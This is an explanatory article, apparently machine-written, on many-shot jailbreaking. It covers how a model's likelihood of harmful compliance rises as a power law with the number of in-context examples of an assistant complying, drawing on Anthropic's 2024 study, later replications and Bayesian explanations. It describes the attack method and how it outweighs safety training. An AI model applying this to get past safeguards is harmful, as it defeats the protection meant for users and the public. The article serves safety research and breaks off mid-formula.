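# How harmful compliance grows with the number of in-context demonstrations: the power law and its explanations

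## Background: learning from examples in the prompt, safety training and log-likelihood

Large language models can learn a task from examples in their input, with no further training. Much of their usefulness depends on this ability, called in-context learning, but they can also learn tasks this way that their developers don't want them to learn. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) showed that a model trained to refuse harmful requests becomes more likely to comply as its prompt includes more examples of an assistant complying, and that this trend follows a power law. Language models output probabilities, so explaining the power law means explaining how those probabilities change as examples are added.

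### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives the example of an imaginary model that continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. To produce text, a program picks one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. This process is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers on different runs.

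The probabilities start out as raw scores, one per token. The model raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. Since *e* to any power is positive, every token keeps some probability, however small. (Some products cut off the unlikeliest tokens before sampling. That changes what users see, but not the probabilities the model computed.)

The prompt is the text a user supplies, and the context window is the most text a model can take in at once. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. Anthropic noted that by April 2024 some held 1,000,000 or more, the length of several long novels. Prompts with hundreds of examples became practical only with that growth.

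### Learning from examples in the prompt

If a prompt reads "hot, cold; tall, short; early," a capable model will very probably continue with "late", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. Given "early" alone, it would more likely continue with "morning" or "in the day". The two complete pairs set a pattern that changes the probabilities. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) uses antonym production as one of its simple language tasks, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains the same idea with word translation. Each complete pair is a demonstration, or shot, and *n* is the number of shots in the prompt.

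The term became common with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights (adjustable numbers) that OpenAI introduced in 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept the weights fixed and tested the model with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as would fit in its window of 2,048 tokens, usually 10 to 100. Performance generally improved with the number of demonstrations, and larger models gained more from them.

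How a model with fixed weights learns from examples in its prompt is only partly understood. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) call the mechanisms "still largely unknown" but offer a partial explanation. They show that when one of the blocks that make up such a model processes a prompt with examples, it computes the same thing as a block with slightly different weights would compute without the examples. On that account, the examples act like a small amount of training that lasts only as long as they stay in the prompt.

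Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one it met in training. Jurafsky and Martin lean towards something like recognition. They suggest that demonstrations help mainly by showing what the task is and what form the answer takes, and that even demonstrations with wrong answers can help. They also note that further examples bring diminishing returns. If demonstrations mostly show a model which of its existing abilities to use, then examples of harmful behaviour need not teach it any harmful behaviour it could not already produce.

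### Base models, post-training and refusal

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not necessarily answer the user. Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025 draft) gives an example from early work with GPT models. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which is a reasonable guess about what text might come next.

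Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on instructions paired with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning or a similar method on pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, to make the preferred kind more likely. Both stages include requests for help with wrongdoing, with a polite refusal as the good response. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment by Bianchi and colleagues in which adding only 500 safety examples to a large set of ordinary instructions substantially reduced a model's harmfulness.

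Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. For GPT-5, the company changed the reward to a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer therefore gets zero reward however helpful it is, while a safe partial answer can still score well. Both methods make the harmful answer less likely but cannot make it impossible, because the model's formula gives every sequence of tokens some probability.

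The simplest test case is a questionnaire that gives a model unpleasant statements about its personality, such as that it enjoys deceiving people, and asks for a yes or a no. A post-trained assistant will nearly always answer "no". A "yes" counts as harmful compliance, meaning that the model gives an answer that post-training taught it to refuse or avoid. This is much milder than giving dangerous instructions, but the whole answer can be a single token, whose probability a researcher can read directly from the model.

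### Negative log-likelihood

Researchers usually report that probability on a logarithmic scale. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an answer with probability *p* is minus the natural logarithm of *p*:

NLL = −ln *p*

An answer with probability 1 has a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and one in a million gives 13.8. Each drop of 2.3 means the answer is ten times as probable. Developers minimise the NLL, averaged over tokens, when they train a base model.

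NLL is useful when the answer is rare. Suppose that adding demonstrations raises the probability of "yes" from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The NLL falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a large and easily measured change. If a researcher instead sampled 100 answers in each condition and counted the share that were "yes" (the success rate), the chance of seeing even one "yes" would be about 0.01% in the first condition and 1% in the second. The researcher would almost certainly record zero both times. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) gives a more extreme example, in which sampling cannot tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰ because both are much smaller than one in the number of samples. The corresponding NLLs are 23 and 46. Rare outputs also occur in practice. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), some queries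 produced a harmful output only after 10,000 samples or more.

The NLL has drawbacks too. It measures how unlikely one particular answer is, but a harmful request usually has a great many harmful answers in different words. A model may give each wording a tiny probability and still be quite likely to produce one of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) faced this problem when estimating how often a model would give correct instructions of a forbidden kind. Using log-probabilities was no longer efficient, so the study sampled 100 outputs per query (500 where correct instructions were rare), which took far more compute.

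An answer's NLL also depends on its length. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the tokens' NLLs add up. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has an NLL of 10.5, even though the model predicted every token well. The NLL of a long answer is therefore not comparable with the NLL of a one-word answer such as "yes".

If "yes" has probability 0.5 on one question and one in a million on another, the average probability is about 0.25, but the average NLL is about 7.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.0007. A single question on which "yes" is very unlikely can therefore dominate an average NLL while barely affecting a success rate.

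### Reading a power law

A power law for the NLL has the form

NLL(*n*) = *C*·*n*^(−α) + *K*

Here *C* sets the height of the curve, the exponent α sets how fast it falls, and the offset *K* is the level it approaches however many shots the prompt contains. With *K* at zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log NLL = log *C* − α·log *n*

which is the equation of a straight line. On log-log axes, where each equal step along either axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, a power law therefore appears as a straight line with slope −α. The line has no point for zero shots, because zero has no logarithm. Its intercept is the height at *n* = 1, where the NLL equals *C*.

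An exponential decay falls by a fixed proportion each time a fixed number of shots is added, whereas a power law does so each time *n* is multiplied by a fixed factor. The table compares two invented curves that have the same value at one shot and at four. The power law has *C* = 8, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0, so its NLL halves whenever *n* quadruples. The exponential curve's NLL halves with every three additional shots.

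| Shots (*n*) | NLL, power law | Probability | NLL, exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.0003 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.000004 | 0.999996 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 0.61 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

On log-log axes the exponential bends downwards, though it would be straight if only the NLL axis were logarithmic. A power law with a positive *K* bends the other way and levels off. Over a narrow range of *n* all of these can look straight, so convincing evidence for a power law requires data across a wide range of shots.

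Under the power law, the NLL in the table falls by the same factor from each row to the next, but the probability stays under 2% up to four shots and then rises past a third by 64. Someone who looked only at the success rate might mistake this smooth trend for a sudden jump at some threshold.

The intercept and the exponent affect harmful compliance differently. If a developer doubles *C* and leaves α at 0.5, the line moves up in parallel and reaching any given NLL takes four times as many shots, which delays harmful compliance by a fixed factor. If the developer instead halves α to 0.25, the line becomes shallower and each halving of the NLL takes sixteen times as many shots, up from four times.

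### Bayes' rule in log-odds form

The leading explanations of the curve rely on Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. The rule is easiest to use with log-odds. If a hypothesis has probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1−*p*), and its log-odds are the logarithm of that. An even chance has log-odds of 0, likelier hypotheses have positive values and unlikelier ones negative values. In these units the rule is an addition:

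posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + evidence

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before an observation, and the posterior is its probability afterward. The evidence is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

*Bayes' rule*, part of Arbital's online guide to mathematics, gives an everyday example. Either Andrew or Betty will collect a friend from the airport, and the friend has no idea which, so the prior log-odds for Betty are 0. The car that arrives is blue, and Andrew is twice as likely as Betty to take the blue car, which contributes −0.69. The driver honks, which Betty is four times as likely to do, contributing +1.39. The car is on time, which is twice as likely with Betty, contributing +0.69. The total is +1.39, or odds of 4 to 1, so there is an 80% probability that the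 driver is Betty.

The friend can add the figures only because the three clues are independent given who is driving. If Betty honked only when she had the blue car, the friend could not simply add the figures for the honk and the car.

Equally strong pieces of evidence change the log-odds by equal amounts, but not the probability. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of one in a thousand (−6.9 in log-odds) and each observation is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Its probability is 3% after five observations, 51% after ten and 97% after fifteen, following an S-shaped curve. A low prior delays this rise but does not prevent it unless the prior is exactly zero. In that case the log-odds are minus infinity, and as Arbital points out, no finite amount of evidence can change that.

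In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) apply this arithmetic to language models, treating demonstrations as the evidence. They ask whether post-training only lowers the prior of the unwanted behaviour or changes what the model knows about it. If it only lowers the prior, enough demonstrations should outweigh it. Harmful compliance rises smoothly with *n*, approximately following a power law. This raises the questions of why it takes that shape and whether the shape means that safety training can only postpone the behaviour.

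## What was measured, and the curve that was fitted

By 2023 researchers knew that a few demonstrations could sometimes get a post-trained model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic raised the number of demonstrations into the hundreds. It published the results on 2 April 2024, after warning other AI developers, and presented a revised version that December at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. As the number of demonstrations grew, Cem Anil and 33 co-authors measured how often a model gave a harmful answer and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of particular harmful answers. They fitted their curve to the NLL.

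### The models and the tests

Anthropic tested its own Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. All five date from 2023 and are now several generations old. The team left out Google's models because Google did not give outsiders the log-probabilities needed to compute the NLL. Llama 2 70B's context window of 4,096 tokens limited how many shots it could receive.

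All five models were tested on the yes/no personality questionnaire. Its main part covers psychopathy, and other parts cover narcissism, Machiavellianism, the view that the ends justify the means, and a wish to acquire resources. Each trait has 2,000 questions.

Claude 2.0 also took two tests with longer answers. The insult test has 568 everyday questions, such as whether the model knows anything about Cantonese opera, and the harmful answer is a string of insults. The request test uses prompts that break AI companies' usage policies in four categories: violence and hatred, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. A harmful answer to one of these prompts can run to several paragraphs.

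A "yes" is easy to count, but for the longer answers Anthropic had Claude 2.0 itself judge whether each sampled answer was harmful. Its verdicts matched the labels on about 98% of 2,000 hand-labelled answers from the request test.

### Averaging the NLL

For most of its experiments, Anthropic drew the demonstrations and the final question from the same collection. The researchers then read off the probability that the model gave to the harmful answer stored with that final question. If the answer had several tokens, they added up the tokens' NLLs without dividing by the answer's length. They repeated this over many random draws and took the average:

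NLL(*n*) = average of −ln *P*(harmful answer, given *n* demonstrations and the question)

Because a model computes a probability for every token in the text it processes, a single pass over 128 question-and-answer pairs yields 128 measurements, one for each answer, with every earlier pair counting as a demonstration. This takes much less computation than a separate pass for each measurement. The measurements at different values of *n* also share most of their questions, which reduces the noise between them and probably makes the plotted curves look smoother than independent samples would. But the method adds a small bias to the average, which disappears as the sample grows.

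The published curves have no error bars. Anthropic argued that a trend visible across many datasets is more useful than a precise estimate on one. It also kept most of the models, data and code private, so outsiders cannot check the fits directly.

For a one-token answer, the average NLL sets a minimum for the average probability. For instance, if the average NLL is 2, the average probability of "yes" is at least 13.5% and may be much higher.

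### The curve

Anthropic reported that the average NLL followed a power law, *C*·*n*^(−α) + *K*, on all three tests. On the personality questionnaire, all five models' curves became straight lines on log-log axes, but only "with enough shots". The formula fits less well at small *n*.

The share of harmful answers does not grow as a power of *n*, and could not for long, since a share cannot exceed 100%. Readers could easily think it does from Anthropic's summary for a general audience, which described the technique's effectiveness as increasing according to a power law.

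### Success rates

The table gives the percentage of Claude 2.0's sampled answers that Anthropic's classifier judged harmful on the request test.

| Shots (*n*) | Violence and hatred | Deception | Discrimination | Regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
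| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Every figure in the original is a multiple of 1/256, so a reading of 0.4% is probably one answer out of 256. The classifier's error rate was about 2%, so the readings up to eight shots can't be distinguished from zero.

If the success rate followed a power law, each doubling of *n* would multiply it by the same factor. For deception, the factor is 3.1 from 16 to 32 shots, 2.0 from 32 to 64 and 1.4 from 64 to 128. The rates stay near zero, climb quickly and then more slowly, as in the lower and middle parts of an S-shaped curve.

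The other tests reached the top of the S-shaped curve. On the personality questionnaire, all five models gave the harmful answer nearly every time at around 128 shots. On the insult test, Claude 2.0's rate of harmful responses passed 50% at about 8 shots and 90% at about 256. Anthropic summarised the attack on the request test as having no effect at 5 shots and working consistently at 256, but "consistently" overstates the result, given rates between 39% and 73% at 205 shots.

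A separate group within the team repeated the request experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Claude 2.0 complied with none of the 200 requests when asked directly. With 128 shots, the success rate was 31%, near the bottom of the range in the table.

For a one-token answer, the S follows from the power law. With *K* at zero, the probability of "yes" on a question whose NLL follows the curve exactly is

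*p*(*n*) = *e*^(−*C*·*n*^(−α))

Plotted against log *n*, the probability follows a Gompertz curve, which has a lopsided S shape. It rises fastest where the NLL is 1 and the probability is 37%. There, a doubling of *n* adds roughly α/4 to the probability, or about 13 percentage points when α is 0.5.

### What the NLL of a long answer measures

No such formula links the NLL to the success rate when answers are long. In Anthropic's plots for the request test, the NLL ranges between roughly 400 and 560 over 1 to 64 shots. An NLL of 400 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. Yet at 64 shots, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests in three of the four categories.

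The figures are compatible because the NLL refers to one particular wording of the answer, which has the probability

*P*(this answer) = *P*(the model complies) × *P*(this wording, if it complies)

and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

NLL = −ln *P*(the model complies) − ln *P*(this wording, if it complies)

The wording contributes almost the whole total, even for a model that is entirely willing to comply.

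The same sum shows that willingness can explain only part of the fall. If a model's chance of complying with a request rises from 0.4% to 37%, about what happened on average for deception between 1 and 64 shots, the compliance term falls from 5.5 to 1.0, a change of 4.5. Had the chance started at one in a billion, the change would still be only about 20. The plotted NLLs appear to fall by tens, perhaps by as much as a hundred in some categories. If so, much of the fall must come from the wording term. Demonstrations show the model the length, layout and tone of the answers, which makes the next answer of the same kind easier to predict, whether or not the model has become more willing to give it.

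So a power law on the request test reflects both growing willingness and growing familiarity with a style. The personality questionnaire measures harmful compliance more cleanly, because its answers are "yes" or "no" and there is almost no style to learn.

### How many shots reach a threshold

The formula can also give the number of shots that brings the NLL down to a chosen threshold *T*. With *K* at zero, setting *C*·*n*^(−α) equal to *T* and solving for *n* gives

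*n* = (*C*/*T*)^(1/α)

Because of the power 1/α, the number of shots needed to reach the threshold is very sensitive to the exponent. Suppose "yes" has an NLL of 8 at one shot (a probability of about one in 3,000) and the threshold is an even chance (an NLL of 0.69). Then *C*/*T* is 11.5. If further safety training doubled *C* to 16, the one-shot probability would drop to about one in 9 million, since doubling an NLL squares the probability. The table shows how much later the threshold would be reached at different exponents.

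| Exponent α | Shots needed, *C* = 8 | Shots needed, *C* = 16 | Effect of doubling *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42 billion | 43 trillion | 1,024 times as many |
| 0.25 | 17,700 | 284,000 | 16 times as many |
| 0.5 | 133 | 533 | 4 times as many |
| 1 | 12 | 23 | 2 times as many |
| 1.5 | 5 | 8 | 1.6 times as many |

Doubling *C* multiplies the number of shots needed to reach any given threshold by 2^(1/α). Halving α squares that number, a far larger change when the number is already in the hundreds. Anthropic therefore treated the exponent as the important quantity when testing whether further training helps.

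According to the paper, a unit increase in the intercept causes an exponential increase in the number of shots needed. The intercept here is best understood as ln *C*, the height of the line on log-log axes. Adding 1 to ln *C* multiplies the number of shots by *e*^(1/α), which is 7.4 at α = 0.5 and about 22,000 at α = 0.1. As a function of *C* itself, the number of shots grows only as a power.

Whether a delay matters also depends on the size of the model's context window. If each yes/no question and its answer used 40 tokens, a window of 1,000,000 tokens would hold 25,000 such pairs. In the row for α = 0.25, that is enough when *C* is 8 but far too few when *C* is 16.

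A positive offset changes the arithmetic. The formula becomes

*n* = (*C*/(*T* − *K*))^(1/α)

which has a solution only if *K* is below *T*. If *K* equals or exceeds the threshold, no number of shots is enough. For a single yes/no question, *K* sets a ceiling of *e*^(−*K*) on the probability of "yes". An offset of 0.01 allows it to approach 99%, while an offset of 3 would hold it under 5% for ever. A developer could therefore in principle defeat the effect by raising *K* and leaving the exponent alone, and Anthropic named this as one of two kinds of effective solution, the other being to reduce the slope.

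### Estimating the exponents

The figures below are rough estimates of α for each kind of test, with *K* taken as zero. They are based on the curves' heights and spans, read from the axes of Anthropic's plots, and the fitted values may differ.

On the request test, a curve that covered the plot's whole height, from 560 to 400, while *n* went from 1 to 64 would have

α = ln(560/400) / ln 64 ≈ 0.08

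The plot shows four categories at different heights, so any one curve probably covers a smaller vertical range. Values appear similar in the plots for the insult test. For long answers, α is therefore about 0.1 or lower.

On the personality questionnaire the NLL covers a much wider range, from around 10 to around 0.001 or below. A curve that falls by a factor of 1,000 while the number of shots grows 64-fold has

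α = ln 1000 / ln 64 ≈ 1.7

α for one-token answers appears to be above 1, allowing for models whose curves fall less steeply. At the bottom of this range, the NLL almost equals the remaining probability of "no", so at an NLL of 0.001 the model still answers "no" about once in a thousand tries. Under the power law, doubling the number of shots in that part of the curve cuts the chance of the safe answer by a constant factor.

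The fitted slopes don't show that models learn to say "yes" more than ten times as fast as they learn to write harmful paragraphs. The average NLL of a set of answers can't fall below their entropy, a measure of how much they vary once the question is known. The entropy is zero for one-word answers that all point the same way, but large for paragraphs. The true *K* for paragraphs must therefore be large too, and a fit that sets it to zero will give too shallow a slope. Suppose the NLL of some long answer were exactly 300 + 200·*n*^(−0.5). It would fall from 500 at one shot to 325 at 64, and a straight line between those two points on a log-log plot would have a slope of only about −0.1, although the exponent is 0.5.

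This also limits how well the table of shots applies to paragraphs. Its threshold is an NLL of 0.69, an even chance of one exact answer, which makes sense when the answer is "yes". But no sensible number of shots would bring the NLL of a particular essay down that far, and a model can be complying with most requests long before then.

### Harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve

For comparison, Anthropic used six benchmarks unrelated to safety: LogiQA (logical reasoning), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), Winogrande (working out what an ambiguous word refers to), TriviaQA (general knowledge), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CREAK (judging whether claims about people, places and things are true). On each, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the target answer fell roughly as a power law in the number of demonstrations.

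This comparison used the base model for Claude 2.0, before any post-training, so safety training cannot have produced the shape of the curve. The shape looks more like a general feature of in-context learning. Anthropic cites earlier work by Xiong and colleagues, who found a similar law for ordinary text, in which the loss on each token falls as a power of the number of tokens before it.

Anthropic took the resemblance as "some evidence" that harmful compliance and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. That caution is appropriate, because many unrelated processes produce power laws and curves with three adjustable numbers can fit much data. The team supported the idea with a simplified mathematical model, in which part of the network averages information over the demonstrations and a power law results, but left testing it on real models to later work. If the mechanism is shared,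 a developer who tries to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour in context risks damaging its ability to learn useful tasks the same way.

### Larger models and two refinements

Anthropic also fitted a power law to each of five Claude 2.0 models of different sizes, all trained with reinforcement learning. Larger models generally needed fewer shots to reach a given probability of harmful compliance, because their exponents were larger. On many tasks, larger models learn faster from their prompts. Anthropic found this worrying because larger models also tend to be more capable of harm.

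A difference in exponents matters more as the number of shots grows. For example, if two models both have an NLL of 8 at one shot but have exponents of 0.5 and 1, their NLLs at 4 shots are 4 and 2. At 64 shots they are 1 and 0.125, which correspond to probabilities of 37% and 88%.

For smaller numbers of shots Anthropic proposed a modified formula, the bounded power law:

NLL(*n*) = *C*₀·(1 + *n*/*n*₀)^(−α) + *K*

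Here *C*₀ is the height of the curve above the offset at zero shots, and *n*₀ is roughly the number of shots at which the demonstrations start to have a marked effect. When *n* is much smaller than *n*₀, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is nearly flat. When *n* is much larger, the formula becomes an ordinary power law with *C* equal to *C*₀·*n*₀^α. The ordinary law gives an infinite NLL at zero shots, which no real model has, whereas this one gives *C*₀ + *K*. Anthropic fitted it to models of four sizes on the psychopathy questions and found that it described the data well even at small *n*, but acknowledged that it might fit better only because it has one more adjustable parameter.

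The second refinement, the double scaling law, combines shots and model size in one formula. If *N* is the number of weights in the model,

NLL(*n*, *N*) = *C*₀·(1 + *n*/*n*₀)^(−α) + *D*·(1 + *N*/*N*₀)^(−β)

where *D*, *N*₀ and β are further constants. The term for model size takes the place of *K*. A larger model therefore has a lower offset, while the exponent α is the same for every size. Using this formula, Anthropic drew lines of constant NLL that show how many extra demonstrations a smaller model needs to match a larger one. The formula fitted models of up to 52 billion weights, from a family older than Claude 2.0, on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

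The formula did not appear to hold on the psychopathy questions. Anthropic gave no reason, but its other results suggest one. In the formula, α does not depend on model size, but in the experiment with the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents. Size may lower the offset on mathematics problems and raise the exponent on personality questions. This matters for forecasting because a larger model's advantage widens with every shot if size raises the exponent, whereas if size only lowers the offset, the larger model gains as much from its first demonstrations as a smaller one.

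### Later tests on Llama 3.1 8B

Outside tests were valuable because the models and data were closed, and many used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights anyone can download. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reproduced the power law in the NLL on the post-trained version of that model. They used 0 to 48 shots, with 100 prompts at each step, and plotted the NLL per token. Dividing by answer length lowers *C*, so the heights of their curves cannot be compared with Anthropic's, but it should leave the exponent roughly unchanged. The replication is not wholly independent, because Panickssery was also an author of the Anthropic study.

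On insults, the slope of their fitted line was −0.013. Their horizontal axis appears to be in doublings of *n*, which would make α about 0.02 or 0.04, depending on the base of their logarithm. Both values fit the estimate of 0.1 or lower for long answers. Two AI judges classed 2% of the model's replies as inappropriate at zero shots, 42% at four shots, and 96% or 97% at 48. By these estimates of α, the average NLL per token fell by only 7% to 15% over the same range of shots, so a small change in the average can accompany an almost complete change in behaviour.

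On three sets of harmful requests, the judges found 1% to 8% of replies inappropriate at zero shots and 21% to 46% at the longest prompts Ackerman and Panickssery could use. For one of these sets, they estimated that harmful answers begin to appear once the NLL per token reaches about 1.0. This threshold is usable for long answers, but they interpolated it from one dataset, and another set of answers would probably need a different threshold.

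Arora and colleagues also fitted the power law to the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, on tests that included personality questions. The error, measured on probabilities rather than on the NLL, was about 7% of the average probability.

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the success rate on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models did not rise steadily with the number of shots, and that the length of the context mattered more. However, the power law applies to the NLL, and a success rate can behave differently.

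## The Bayesian model: demonstrations as evidence against a prior

A power law describes how the NLL falls but does not explain why. The best-known explanation starts from the variety of text in a base model's training data. Biographies, recipes, court judgments and forum arguments each have their own habits, so good prediction depends on which kind of text the model is continuing. On this view, a trained model is a mixture of many modes of behaviour, and the prompt is evidence about which mode applies. If a prompt contains fifty exchanges in which an assistant agrees with an unpleasant statement about itself, the evidence favours a mode in which the assistant agrees with the fifty-first statement too.

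The theory requires only that the model's output probabilities change as Bayes' rule would change them. The network doesn't need to hold an explicit list of modes or do the calculation.

### Inferring the kind of document

According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie, Liang and colleagues were the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). In their example, the prompt has two complete lines, "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Short biographies on Wikipedia tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model trained on them learns to predict that order when the opening words look biographical. No biography jumps from "German"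 to "Mahatma Gandhi", but each line of the prompt still looks more like part of a biography than like anything else.

To make this precise, Xie and colleagues assumed that every training document has a hidden "concept", which determines how its words follow one another. A model that has learned the whole distribution of documents then predicts by a weighted average:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

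Demonstrations change the second factor. After *n* demonstrations, the weight of any wrong concept relative to the one that generated them has changed by a factor of *e*^(*n*·*r*). Here *r* is the average, over the demonstrations, of the natural log of *p*_wrong/*p*_right, where *p*_wrong and *p*_right are a demonstration's probabilities under the wrong concept and the right one. As *n* grows, *r* settles at a negative number, so the factor shrinks towards zero and the prediction, averaged over concepts, approaches the right concept's prediction.

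This works only if each demonstration adds more information about the concept than is lost through the unnatural joins between demonstrations. Longer demonstrations meet this condition more easily because every token adds information. Xie and colleagues proved that, under this condition and some milder ones, the model's most likely answer becomes the best possible one as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity. The theorem covers only the top answer in that limit and doesn't give a curve for finite numbers of demonstrations, such as ten or a hundred.

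They also trained small models from scratch on artificial text generated by five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, up to 64, and with their length. When the training text came from a single concept, extra demonstrations did not help, as the theory predicts, because there was nothing to infer. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training text. On this account, demonstrations can increase harmful compliance only by raising the weight of a mode that training has already put into the model.

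### From documents to characters

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) applied the mixture idea to bad behaviour. It splits a model's output distribution into an ill-behaved component and a well-behaved one. The prior on the ill-behaved component measures how well aligned the model is, and a small prior means undesired text is rare.

The substantive claim is that the two components act as rival hypotheses, each with its own stable predictions, and that text in the prompt shifts weight between them by Bayes' rule. The split itself is always possible. If a distribution is divided into any two parts, its average behaviour lies between theirs, so one part is at least as bad as the whole and the other at least as good.

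A more recent version replaces kinds of text with characters. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a base model as able to simulate many characters from its training data, and post-training as selecting and refining one of them, the Assistant. They don't claim the idea is original and are unsure how complete it is. They also recall that Askell and colleagues (2021) got an assistant from a base model by putting fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant into the prompt. If fourteen helpful conversations can select a helpful character, it's unsurprising that many harmful ones can select a different one.

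### The two-mode case

The simplest model has two modes, a harmful one with prior π and a safe one with prior 1−π. If the demonstrations are independent once the mode is fixed, the evidence from each one simply adds to the prior log-odds. If every demonstration contributes the same amount ℓ, the log-odds of the harmful mode after *n* demonstrations are

log-odds(*n*) = log(π/(1−π)) + *n*ℓ

Converted back into a probability, this is

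*p*(*n*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−log-odds(*n*)))

which follows an S-shaped curve in *n*. The two modes are equally probable when the log-odds are zero, so the crossover point is at

*n* = −log(π/(1−π)) / ℓ

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to yes/no personality questions. It assumes that each answer in the prompt that a mode would not have given lowers that mode's log-probability by a fixed amount. When every demonstration matches the harmful mode, only the safe mode loses log-probability, so *n* demonstrations again add *n*ℓ to the log-odds of the harmful mode. The paper also assumes that the probability of the harmful answer equals the probability of the harmful mode.

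Suppose, then, that post-training has left the harmful mode a prior of one in a million, and that ℓ is 0.2, meaning that each demonstration is about 22% more likely under the harmful mode than under the safe one. With the probability of "yes" equal to that of the harmful mode, the model gives these values:

| Shots (*n*) | Log-odds | Probability of "yes" | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −13.6 | 0.0000012 | 13.6 |
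| 16 | −10.6 | 0.000025 | 10.6 |
| 32 | −7.4 | 0.0006 | 7.4 |
| 64 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| 96 | 5.4 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 128 | 11.8 | 0.99999 | 0.000008 |

The crossover comes at about 69 shots. By 32 shots the log-odds have moved nearly halfway there, but "yes" is still too rare to show up in a hundred samples.

Suppose further safety training cuts the prior a thousandfold, to one in a billion. The starting log-odds fall by ln 1000, or 6.9. At 0.2 per demonstration, it takes about 35 more shots to make that up, which moves the crossover from 69 to 104. Each tenfold cut in the prior adds 11.5 shots, and halving it adds three or four. By contrast, halving ℓ to 0.1 doubles the crossover to 138 shots, the same effect as cutting the prior a millionfold.

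### The law of Arora and colleagues

Arora and colleagues turned this reasoning into a formula that researchers can fit to measured curves. Their Theorem 1 allows any finite number of modes (they call them tasks). Mode *m* has prior π*ₘ* and gives the demonstrated answer probability *Pₘ*. After *n* demonstrations, its posterior is proportional to π*ₘ* × *Pₘⁿ*. The probability of the same answer on the next question is the average of the *Pₘ*, weighted by these posteriors:

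*p*(*n*) = Σ π*ₘ* *Pₘ*^(*n*+1) / Σ π*ₘ* *Pₘ*^*n*

The extra power in the numerator is the next answer itself.

In its general form the law has too many unknowns. With five modes there are 25 probabilities, one for each mode's view of each mode's answers, and five priors. Most of these leave no direct trace in the data, which shows only how probable the demonstrated answer becomes. Arora and colleagues therefore grouped all the rival modes together and added a coefficient for how much each demonstration counts. They write the coefficient as *K*, which would clash with the offset of the power law, so it appears as κ below:

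*p*(*n*) = [π₊ *P*₊^(κ*n*+1) + π₋ *P*₋^(κ*n*+1)] / [π₊ *P*₊^(κ*n*) + π₋ *P*₋^(κ*n*)]

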